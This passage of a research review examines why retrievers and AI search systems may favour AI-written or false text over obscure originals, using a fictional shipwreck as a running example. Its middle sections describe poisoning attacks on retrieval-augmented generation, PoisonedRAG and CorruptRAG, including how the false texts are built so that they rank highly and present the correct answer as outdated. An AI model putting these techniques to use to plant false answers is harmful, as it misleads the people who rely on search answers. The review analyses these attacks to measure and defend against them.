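All four neural retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real Bing questions with passages that people marked as relevant. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) examined whether the bias existed before this step. They took four unsupervised retrievers, which had not yet been trained on people's relevance judgments, and tested them on the same pairs before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. The results below are again relative differences for first place.

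| Retriever | SciFact before | SciFact after | NQ320K before | NQ320K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3% | −75.9% | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever (All) | +8.4% | −71.4% | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Before fine-tuning, four of the eight results favored AI text and four favored human text, so source bias isn't built into dense retrieval. After fine-tuning, seven favored AI text. But three of the eight results moved toward human text. E5's preference for AI text on SciFact, for example, fell from extreme to moderate. Xion and Nejdl therefore overstate the change when they call it a consistent shift toward AI text.

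Some of the figures are also based on few questions. After fine-tuning, AugTriever (TQGen+) put a relevant abstract first for only about 10% of the 300 SciFact claims, down from 46%. Its −75.9% figure comes from just 9 human abstracts and 20 AI ones ranked first. Contriever gives the most convincing comparison because its accuracy rose slightly and its preference reversed on both collections.

Which text the retrievers favored depended heavily on their training data. After fine-tuning on the human passages of NQ320K instead of MS MARCO, all four retrievers favored human text on NQ320K, by 32.6% to 96.4%. Fine-tuning on SciFact's human passages gave mixed results. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned on the AI rewrites of the two collections, seven of eight results favored AI text, and Contriever on NQ320K went from favoring human text by 96.4% to favoring AI text by 49.7%. A retriever trained on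 data from a web full of AI text could therefore acquire a preference for it.

Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs. They attached a word-prediction layer to each retriever to measure how predictable each passage was to that retriever, then counted how often the more predictable version also got the higher relevance score. The rates stayed near the 50% expected by chance. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for the unsupervised Contriever and 46.1% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, although the retriever favored AI text by then. The added layer came from the original BERT and may no longer have suited the fine-tuned retrievers, which could have made the measurement less accurate. Even so, perplexity looks like a poor explanation for which of two versions ranks higher.

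### What the training examples teach

In relevance training, a retriever gets a question, a *positive* passage that someone marked as relevant, and *negative* passages that nobody marked. Training adjusts the retriever until it scores the positive higher than the negatives. If positives also tend to be better written, the retriever can learn to score good writing higher, because writing quality helps it tell positives from negatives.

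*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. Its measure compares the human-written and AI-written passages in the top five results, weighted by position, and runs from −1 (all AI) to 1 (all human). A list that alternates between AI and human passages, starting with AI, scores −0.28.

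Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels. They favored AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, though a few of the differences were not statistically significant. Five newer, general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. GTE favored AI text in 13 collections, while BCE favored human text in 12. Because results vary by retriever and companies rarely say which one they use, it is risky to assume that a current AI search system favors AI text.

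Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, which raised the number of results favoring AI text from 16 of 42 to 38. On the MS MARCO collection, Contriever went from +0.280 to +0.012, nearly eliminating its preference for human text. Here too, some results that had strongly favored AI text moved back toward zero. Fine-tuning seems to move retrievers toward a similar, mild preference for AI text, even when their initial preferences were very different.

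The passages labeled relevant in MS MARCO had lower perplexity than the other passages and slightly rarer words, and AI rewrites differed from human text in the same two ways. But across 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.021 and −0.033, so perplexity alone accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. This is consistent with the near-chance results of Xion and Nejdl.

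The vectors gave stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues subtracted the vectors of negatives from those of positives to find the average direction that separates them, and did the same for AI and human text. The two directions were more closely aligned than random ones would be. AI text therefore tends to have some of whatever a retriever learns to reward in positives, even if no single feature such as perplexity captures it.

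The team then tested two corrections, the first of which changes the negatives used in training. A common setup takes some negatives from the positives of other questions and adds one "hard" negative, an unmarked passage that looks relevant. If all negatives are positives for other questions, good writing no longer separates positives from negatives. Retrievers trained this way averaged −0.023, compared with −0.097 for the common setup and −0.109 with hard negatives alone. They were also somewhat less accurate, because they lacked the hard negatives that train a retriever to make fine distinctions.

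The second correction needs no retraining. It uses 1,100 pairs from other collections to compute the average direction from human to AI text, then removes the component along that direction from every passage's vector. Across five collections, this left 10% of ANCE's average bias and 67% of DRAGON's, with the other three retrievers in between. The direction was computed from Llama 2's rewrites, but removing it also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with rewrites by the newer Qwen3-32B.

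Huang and colleagues conclude that relevance training plausibly contributes to source bias but may not be its only cause. Changing the negatives also changes how difficult the training is, so the first correction can't completely isolate writing quality. Neither correction checks facts. If the false articles about Captain Garrick rank higher because of their style, removing that advantage could help the newspaper, but it would equally lower an accurate AI retelling. Detectors of AI text have the same limitation.

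### Pairs with altered facts

Tests that use accurate rewrites can show that a fluent copy outranks its source, but not what happens when the copy is false. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Coverage Under Contradiction* with 63,372 pairs of documents. Llama 3.3 70B found the passage that supported a particular claim and rewrote it to support the opposite. The rest of the document stayed the same, so the two versions differ little in style. In one document, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection, while in the altered copy it "often remains elevated".

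The figures below show how often each retriever scored the original above its altered copy. Qwen3 and Jina are dense retrievers. A "tiny" edit changes less than 2% of the text.

| Retriever | All edits | Tiny edits |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| Jina v5 small | 52.2% | 56.3% |

The dense retrievers barely penalized texts for contradicting the original. This is close to the counting baseline's assumption that either text is equally likely to rank higher, and roughly what one would expect if changing a fact barely changes a text's vector.

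BM25 did better, probably because the edits removed words that the question also used. That would not help the *Hester Vane*'s newspaper report, because the query contains neither captain's name. BM25's 84% on tiny edits may therefore not carry over to questions that ask for a name or date.

Abrishamchian and colleagues also added the altered documents to the pool and measured how many of a topic's claims the top 20 results covered. The covered fraction fell by 0.145 on average for BM25 and by about 0.18 for the dense retrievers. Part of this drop is unrelated to displacement, because the test also added the opposite claims to the list that the results had to cover. Counting how many original documents dropped out of the top 20 would have been more informative. The edits were also imperfect. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one judged that only 58% of the altered documents had stopped supporting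 the original claim, while the other judged that 88% had.

Dai and colleagues changed the style and tried to keep the facts, whereas this test mainly changed the facts. A typical false article about the *Hester Vane* would differ from the newspaper in both style and facts. If the two effects add up, a dense retriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO would score the false article slightly higher for its style and almost no lower for its errors.

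### Fragments and summaries

None of these paired tests separates obscure subjects from familiar ones. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, came closer by testing whether retrievers favor some documents regardless of the question. They first showed that training can cause this by fine-tuning two small retrievers on documents in which the tag "[X]" appeared on 90% of the relevant ones and 10% of the others. In a later test where the tag was unrelated to relevance, these retrievers, unlike BM25, were still worse at finding relevant documents that lacked it.

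The team then looked for a natural version of this tag. They trained a simple classifier on vectors from the BGE retriever to estimate how much each document resembles those people mark as relevant. Documents with low estimates were harder for three neural retrievers to find, even when they were relevant. The gap remained when the team compared Wikipedia paragraphs matched on features such as length, but it was much smaller for BM25. Documents that people had marked as relevant tended to be self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while unmarked documents were more often niche, fragmentary or highly technical.

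This may matter more for obscure facts than source bias does. A few lines in an 1891 newspaper, written for readers who already knew the harbor and the ship, are niche and fragmentary. A modern article called "The Wreck of the Hester Vane" is a self-contained summary, which would give it an advantage even if a person had written it. An accurate article would have the same advantage, so a local historian who published one could give Captain Tull a better chance of appearing in search answers than the scanned newspaper does.

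Other superficial features can outweigh whether a document contains the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that dense retrievers favor short documents, repeated names, exact word matches and relevant material near the beginning. When they combined several of these features in a decoy that didn't contain the answer, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A short page that repeats "Hester Vane" in its opening lines could therefore outrank the newspaper without naming any captain.

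## Experiments that insert false documents

A ranking test can show that a retriever scores a false document above a true one, but not what the answering model does with them. Other researchers have inserted false documents into the pool the retriever searches, or directly into the text the model reads, and then checked the answer. Many of these experiments come from computer security and aim to measure how often an attacker succeeds. They usually record whether the false text reached the model, but rarely what happened to the true text.

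### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for these experiments by identifying two conditions a false text must meet to change an answer. The retriever must place the text in the top *k* results for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and a model that reads it must give the attacker's chosen wrong answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a text that closely resembles the question may rank well without changing the model's answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one of about 30 words in which GPT-4 presents the wrong answer as fact.

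The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections: NQ (Google users' questions), MS MARCO (Bing users' questions) and HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts from Wikipedia. They added five false texts per question to pools of 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine ones. For each question, the system passed the five highest-ranked texts to the model.

The paper's main result is a 90% success rate. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the rate ranged from 88% to 99% when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. A response counted as a success if it contained the wrong answer, a rule that slightly overcounted successes. For GPT-4 on NQ, it gave a rate of 97%, compared with 92% when people read the responses. The false texts rarely surfaced for other questions, reaching the top five results for only 0.3% of the 1,000 checked.

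These models are now several generations old, and the basic setup was simpler than today's AI search, but two other tests come closer to it. When GPT-4 reworded each question before the search, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on NQ and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, the attack succeeded on 72% of NQ questions, 58% of HotpotQA questions and 52% of MS MARCO questions. Query rewriting and repeated searches are now routine, and they seem to weaken this attack but not stop it.

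### How many places were left

Zou and colleagues report what share of the top five passages were false texts, but not whether a passage with the true answer was still among them. Multiplying that share by five gives the average number of places the false texts took, with the rest left for genuine passages. The "plain" rows below come from a comparison in which the researchers inserted only the part of each false text that presents the wrong answer, without the part that resembles the question. The model is PaLM 2.

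| Inserted texts | Collection | Places taken | Places left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | NQ | 4.8 | 0.2 | 97% |
| Full attack | HotpotQA | 5.0 | 0.0 | 99% |
| Full attack | MS MARCO | 4.5 | 0.5 | 91% |
| Plain false text | NQ | 2.4 | 2.6 | 69% |
| Plain false text | HotpotQA | 5.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Plain false text | MS MARCO | 1.8 | 3.2 | 57% |

On HotpotQA, the full attack took practically every place in the top five, displacing any original passages there. On NQ, it left about 20 places for genuine passages across all 100 questions, so at least 80 or so questions had none. The headline result is therefore mostly rank displacement, which the design nearly guarantees by putting five texts built for retrieval into five places. It is weak evidence of how a model chooses between a true and a false account, because the model rarely received a true one.

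The plain rows are more relevant to the *Hester Vane*, since someone who writes a careless article about the wreck isn't trying to match a particular question. False texts that weren't tailored to a question still took about half the places on NQ and a third on MS MARCO. Being short may have helped them, as dense retrievers tend to favor short documents. But nobody ran the same test with accurate texts of the same length, so the experiment can't show whether falsehood contributed to the crowding.

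In another test, the researchers gave PaLM 2 five texts to read, of which a fixed number were false and the rest were genuine passages. These are the success rates.

| False texts among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first row is the most surprising, because one false text succeeded about half the time against four genuine passages. Before the attack, PaLM 2 answered 70 of the 100 NQ questions correctly, so up to 30 of the 48 successes could be on questions it would have got wrong anyway. The attack therefore turned at least 18 correct answers into wrong ones. The same subtraction gives at least 34 for HotpotQA and at least 27 for MS MARCO.

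This is the closest the study comes to measuring answer displacement, but a genuine passage doesn't necessarily state the answer. For example, four general pages about the port would all be genuine even though none would mention Captain Tull.

Raising *k* gives similar evidence. With *k* at 50, five false texts can push out at most five passages, so the original top 45 remain. The attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

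### A single false text

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that PoisonedRAG is costly and easy to notice because it works by outnumbering the texts that support the correct answer. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five passages for 50 NQ questions. For most questions, fewer than three supported the correct answer, so five false texts would outnumber them.

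Their own attack, CorruptRAG, inserts one text per question. It meets the retrieval condition in the same way as PoisonedRAG, but its text mentions the correct answer and presents it as out of date, so the attacker has to know that answer first.

On Natural Questions (NQ), the inserted text was among the five retrieved passages (*k* = 5) for 98% of questions, leaving four places for genuine passages. Four models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the attack. With a single PoisonedRAG text instead, the same models gave the chosen wrong answer 52% to 75% of the time.

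One added text can push only the fifth-ranked passage out of the top five, so rank displacement can't explain most of these successes. Success also stayed about the same when the researchers raised *k* to 30, which leaves 29 places for other passages. The successes could be answer displacement, or the model may have had no passage with the correct answer to begin with, and the results don't separate those two cases.

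The 85% to 97% range probably overstates the danger from ordinary fabrications. Someone who invents Captain Garrick has no reason to mention Captain Tull, let alone say that he is outdated. The single PoisonedRAG text is a better comparison, though part of it also resembles the question.

The objection about outnumbering, however, is weak for obscure facts. If the only original source is one newspaper report, two careless articles already outnumber it. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding more texts with the correct answer cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. More true texts can therefore protect an answer quite well against a plain false claim, but no others exist for the *Hester Vane*.

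Both studies took their questions from standard collections, and most of their printed examples concern well-documented facts, such as when Apple released the iPhone SE and who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme. A model has probably learned such answers in training, and many pages repeat them. Neither study reports separate results for obscure facts. A model would probably accept a false claim about the *Hester Vane* more readily.

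### Clean, misleading and mixed passages

As in *MIRAGE*, some experimenters skip the retriever and choose what the model reads, which shows more directly how it weighs its material.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama answered 49. The models then answered again with three passages to read. Clean passages came from Wikipedia, and a Llama model wrote the false ones to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly without documents failed to do so with them.

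| Passages read | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 38% | 42% |
| Two clean, one false | 42% | 48% |
| One clean, two false | 46% | 58% |
| Three false | 57% | 56% |

In the last row, the models dropped correct knowledge in about 57% of cases, but false passages don't account for all of those failures, because the models also failed in 38% to 42% of cases when every passage was clean. For GPT-4o, replacing all three clean passages with false ones raised the number of failures from 28 to 42 out of 74. Replacing only one raised it by three, which could easily be chance.

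The clean passages probably caused failures because many didn't contain the answer. Yigit-Sert selected them automatically by word matching, and a response that didn't express the correct fact counted as wrong even if it said nothing false.

The confidence scores support this explanation. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, the average with clean passages was at most 0.4, so at least 60% of those wrong answers were hedged. With false passages, at most 20% were. A reader can recover more easily from a hedged answer than from one that confidently names the wrong captain.

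The design measures whether documents override a model's memorized answers. A model probably has no memorized answer about the *Hester Vane*, so the mixed rows matter more here than the last one. But the mixed rows also come from questions the model could answer from memory, which could have helped it identify the false passages.

### When several answers are right

Documents that support one answer can also hide another true answer by outnumbering the documents that support it, even when none of them is false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test collection built from questions about names that several people or things share. For example, a good answer to "When was Michael Jordan born?" gives both 1963, for the basketball player, and 1956, for a professor of the same name.

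In one test, Llama 3.3 70B answered 200 questions that each had two right answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, and the other had between one and three. None of the documents were false. With all the documents in one prompt, accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. The researchers attribute this to the model favoring the better-documented answer and leaving out the other. The effect is modest, but it suggests that a model can omit a true account simply because another subject has more pages.

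A second test included one document supporting each of the two right answers, then added one to three documents supporting the same wrong answer. The researchers made these by replacing the correct name or date in a real passage with a plausible wrong one, much like changing Tull to Garrick. Accuracy fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG, the study's proposed remedy, did better but also lost accuracy.

The scoring behind the 46% and the 8% was strict. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one, so "Sources disagree: some name Tull and others Garrick" would fail just as an answer naming only Garrick would. The test therefore shows that false claims got into the answers more often, but not how often they replaced the true ones, which is a large difference for a user.

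### Misleading posts that nobody planted

The false documents described so far were all made for experiments. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used existing Reddit posts instead. Their test collection, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 Reddit documents on the same topics. Each claim has a true or false verdict from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, and a model has to decide whether the claim is true.

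All eight models did worse with retrieved documents than without any. With five documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 68.6%, DeepSeek R1 from 70.0% to 57.8%, and o4-mini only from 63.7% to 63.1%. For 44.8% of claims, the top five documents included at least one that the researchers had labeled misleading.

When the models read only misleading documents, their accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports an average relative drop of 46.5%, but its table gives about 43% for all eight models. The 46.5% figure matches the average without OLMo-1B, the smallest model.

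Part of this drop comes from how the researchers defined "misleading." They showed GPT-4 a claim with one document and labeled the document misleading if GPT-4 then gave the wrong verdict. So they selected documents that went with wrong answers, then found that other models answered wrongly too. They also didn't check whether GPT-4 would have been wrong without the document. In their own test, GPT-4o was wrong on about a third of the claims without any documents, so some harmless posts may have been labeled misleading only because the claim was hard.

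Some evidence suggests the result isn't purely circular. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabeled a sample, their labels mostly matched GPT-4's. Four people also judged 64 claims. The two who knew little about politics did better with the documents than without them, while the two experts did well either way. The models did worse with the documents, but four people are too few for a general comparison.

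The results with ordinary retrieval did not have this selection problem, and the effect was much smaller. Accuracy with five documents fell by 0.5 to 12 percentage points.

The misleading posts rarely contained an outright falsehood. In one example, the model treated a writer's opinion as evidence, and in another it confused figures from two different years. A model could make this kind of error about the *Hester Vane* without any fabricated page. An accurate page about another wreck, or about William Garrick's command of a different ship, might mislead it. But political claims attract plenty of discussion, and RAGuard doesn't pair each misleading post with a true account, so it can't measure whether misleading posts displace true ones.

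### Does repetition win?

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran the most careful test of whether extra copies of a claim sway a model. The claims are about fictional people, buildings and events, so no model could know the answer from training. This makes the test unusually similar to asking about an obscure fact. They made 7,440 pairs of accounts that differ in only one detail, such as a date of birth. Each account is a plain table, so writing style can't affect the comparison.

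Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two versions. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models generally favored the agency's. The researchers then added a second copy of the social media table in three different ways and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

| How the agreement appeared | Average shift | Preferred answer |
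|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points | Government |

The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. A second copy of a table from the same user moved them almost as much as a second user did, while naming two users on one table barely mattered. A person would probably give some weight to a second source and none to the same source repeating itself.

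The experiment has limits that matter for AI search. The copies were identical, so search engines' ordinary deduplication would remove them. The models chose between fixed options without reasoning first, and none was a leading commercial system. Adding an option to say that the question couldn't be answered had limited effect, since most models gave it a low probability even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

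False articles on the web are more likely to be rewordings than exact copies. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested rewordings on yes-or-no questions about disputed topics, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Models first answered without documents, then read up to ten documents that opposed their answer, which were either independent web pages or rewordings of a single page.

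| Model | Changed its answer after independent pages | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade concludes that models can mistake repetition for agreement, but the gap may have a simpler explanation. The collection has fewer than five pages per side for an average question, while GPT-4o could write as many paraphrases as the test needed, so the paraphrases may have had more chances to change the answer. The number of documents needed also supports this explanation. Among the answers that changed, DeepSeek's took an average of 1.5 independent pages but 2.0 paraphrases, and the other models also needed fewer independent pages than paraphrases.

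More importantly, the models in that test saw only one side. When Naphade first gave them one page for each side and then added pages to one side, they changed their answers much less often. Paraphrases now had less effect than independent pages on Llama 3.1 70B, though they could still have more effect on some smaller models. Conflict between the documents seems to make at least one large model discount rewordings. Similarly, Ross and colleagues found that five paraphrases of a true page helped Llama 3.1 8B no more than the page alone.

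The evidence suggests that extra copies of a claim usually move a model toward the answer they support. But repetition isn't necessary for a false claim to win, since a single false text beat several genuine passages in both poisoning studies. It isn't always sufficient either, since Llama 3.1 70B gave less weight to paraphrases when its input also included the opposing side. Repetition can also favor the truth, as extra correct texts did against PoisonedRAG. Still, it puts obscure facts at a disadvantage, because a fabrication is easy to reword many times and the original usually exists only once.

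The newspaper's contradiction also can't protect the answer unless the system retrieves the newspaper. If the Garrick articles have pushed it out of the top five, the model sees only one side, as in Naphade's one-sided test, where paraphrases were most persuasive. Pushing a contradicting source down the rankings can therefore make repetition more effective.

### The order of the documents

Moving an original from first place to fifth may affect the answer, even though it is still in the top five. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models one correct and one incorrect document on 920 biomedical questions, in both orders. Every model was more accurate when the correct document came first, and reversing the order changed 18.6% of answers on average. For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference in accuracy was only 2.1 percentage points and could have been due to chance, so strong order effects aren't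 inevitable.

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) appears to contradict this. The models it tested read one claim from a user and one from a document, and relied more on whichever came immediately before the question.

The two findings may be compatible. Naphade also found a small advantage for the first document, about 3.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and the standard prompt in that study put the question before the documents, so the first document was also the closest to the question. If the advantage comes from closeness to the question, the best position depends on how a company arranges its prompt, which outsiders usually can't see. This explanation needs a direct test, because the comparison between a user's claim and a document's may also involve how much models defer to users.

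Which documents the model reads probably matters more than their order. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the two on 238 RAMDocs questions with more than five candidate documents. Better selection raised accuracy by 3.8 points, whether the model read the selected documents in their initial order or sorted by score. For the *Hester Vane*, this suggests that getting the newspaper into the top five matters more than moving it up within the five.

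### Relevance, wording and stated source

Models also seem to prefer documents that are more relevant to the question and documents that a language model wrote, according to earlier research that Schuster and colleagues review. A preference for AI-written text would add to any source bias in the retriever, so the Garrick articles could gain an advantage both when the retriever ranks them and when the model reads them. Relevance is less likely to favor either account, since the newspaper and the articles both say who was in command.

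The poisoning experiments help show how a false text's wording affects answers. On NQ, a PoisonedRAG text reached the top five for 99% of questions and a CorruptRAG text for 98%. Yet GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 52% of the time after the first and 85% to 89% of the time after the second. Both texts supported the same kind of wrong answer, and the number of copies was the same. The main difference was that the CorruptRAG text also gave a reason to reject the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the text's two main parts left retrieval unchanged at 98% but cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 78%.

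The same technique could presumably work for true claims, though none of these studies tested accurate rebuttals. If a local historian's page cited the 1891 report and explained that several websites wrongly name Garrick, it might help a model answer correctly more than the report alone would. The report predates the error by more than a century, so it can't rebut it.

The source given for a claim has a clear but limited effect on which account a model prefers. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred an account with any source to one without. When both accounts had sources, models overall preferred government agencies, then newspapers, with named individuals and social media users ranked below both. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also preferred newspapers with higher circulation, and most slightly preferred a newspaper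 from the same place as the subject.

Much of this should help the original *Hester Vane* report, which ran in the town's own newspaper, against an anonymous website. But copies have a much larger effect. In Gemma 3 4B, the preference for a government agency over a social media user was 3.4 points, while repeating a table moved the answer by 33.2 points. The source also helps only if the model can see where a passage came from. Naphade's prompts, for example, left out the web address and date of every document.

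Every source in Schuster and colleagues' experiment was also invented. The newspapers combined common names, such as "Herald", with fictional towns, so they had no record of accuracy for the models to rely on, yet the models still preferred them to individuals. A website that publishes the Garrick story under the name of a made-up local paper could therefore get some of the advantage of a real one.

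## Comparisons of famous and obscure facts

If someone asks an AI search system who commanded the *Titanic*, a false page is unlikely to change the answer, because thousands of pages name Edward Smith and the model almost certainly learned his name in training. Facts about the *Hester Vane* have neither protection. The counting formula already puts a fact with a single original at a disadvantage, but obscurity could help a fabrication in other ways. The model may not know the true answer, the retriever may miss the page that states it, and the model may accept a false page more readily. The evidence that models know less about obscure subjects is good, but the evidence that retrievers have more trouble finding pages about them is mixed.

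### What the model already knows

For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, researchers used software to count the documents in several models' training text that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

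Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching training documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents but barely changed on those with few, because the model had already done badly on them.

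Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, it had hardly any advantage over the much smaller GPT-Neo, which has 6 billion parameters and scored 15%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since some questions contain clues, such as a person's name that suggests a nationality.

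These models are now very old. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and two small open models on 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. It divided each category into three tiers with equal total Wikipedia page views. The top tier of rivers has only 81 members. The language models described each subject from memory, and a fact-checking program split the descriptions into claims and looked for support in Wikipedia. The figures below show the percentage of GPT-5's claims for which the program found support.

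| Subjects | Famous | Obscure | Famous, more evidence | Obscure, more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 66% | 53% |
| Disasters | 88% | 63% | 76% | 62% |
| Cars | 77% | 63% | 67% | 59% |

In the first two columns, the program checked claims against the subject's own Wikipedia page. In the last two, which the study labels "+search", it also had pages from a Wikipedia search. GPT-5 didn't receive those pages, so these scores don't show whether search helps a model with obscure subjects.

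They do help with another problem. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because a short page about an obscure river may leave out things that are true. If this explained the low scores, extra evidence should have raised them, but they changed by no more than four points. Scores for famous subjects fell by 8 to 12 points. The checker read only the five best-matching paragraphs for each claim, so the extra pages probably pushed out some useful ones. If so, this was accidental rank displacement by pages that weren't false.

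GPT-5 made nearly as many claims about obscure rivers as about famous ones, on average 27 and 30 per river, even though the checker could support only half of the claims about obscure rivers. It may have been more careful with specific numbers. When Braslavski and colleagues compared river lengths with the database Wikidata, they could check 507 obscure rivers for the small model Qwen2.5-7B but only 420 for GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5 left out the length more often.

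The gap would probably be larger for something like the *Hester Vane*, a schooner known from one newspaper report. The study excluded very short Wikipedia pages, so its "obscure" tier includes far better-known subjects, such as the River Yare in England and the 1977 Vrancea earthquake in Romania.

### What search adds, and what it can take away

A model can use an obscure fact it hasn't memorized if the fact is in the text it is given. When researchers gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that answered each question, the models went from doing worse on rare facts than on common ones to doing slightly better. Mallen and colleagues found that a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retriever beat GPT-3 without one on the 4,000 least popular questions. Obscurity therefore isn't much of a handicap if the model is given the original source and nothing contradicts it.

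Retrieval can also make answers worse, including answers about famous facts. For 10% of PopQA questions, GPT-3 was right on its own but wrong after it was given a retrieved paragraph, which contained the correct answer in only 14% of those cases. For another 17%, GPT-3 was wrong on its own but right with the paragraph, which contained the answer in 88% of those cases. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about George H. W. Bush. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Bush had attended Yale. When given an accurate passage about the Bush presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, it answered Texas A&M.

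Search results can mislead a model about famous facts it would otherwise get right, so Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when a subject's popularity falls below a threshold. This raised GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA to 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question the same way. The system wouldn't search when asked about the *Titanic*, so false pages in the search results couldn't affect its answers. Questions about the *Hester Vane* would still depend entirely on the search results.

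### Whether the retriever finds the original

The best-known evidence that dense retrievers have trouble with obscure names comes from Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They built a dataset, EntityQuestions, by turning Wikidata facts into plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They compared BM25 with DPR, an early dense retriever trained on Google users' questions (NQ). The table shows how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

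| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| Where was this person born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is this person's child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |

DPR did well on the subjects with the most Wikipedia links to them and much worse on those with fewer. BM25 was less affected, probably because it only has to match words, while a dense retriever like DPR has to represent names that were rare or absent in its training data.

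Unfamiliar names were only part of the reason for DPR's low score. Training DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace questions raised its score on other birthplace questions from 25.4% to 73.9%, nearly as high as BM25's. No names appeared in both the training and test questions, so DPR had learned to handle this type of question even for people who were not in its training questions. Most of the improvement came from changing how DPR represented passages. It had previously given passages about birthplaces very similar vectors, which made them hard to tell apart. The training also lowered DPR's score on NQ from 80.1% to 62.8%.

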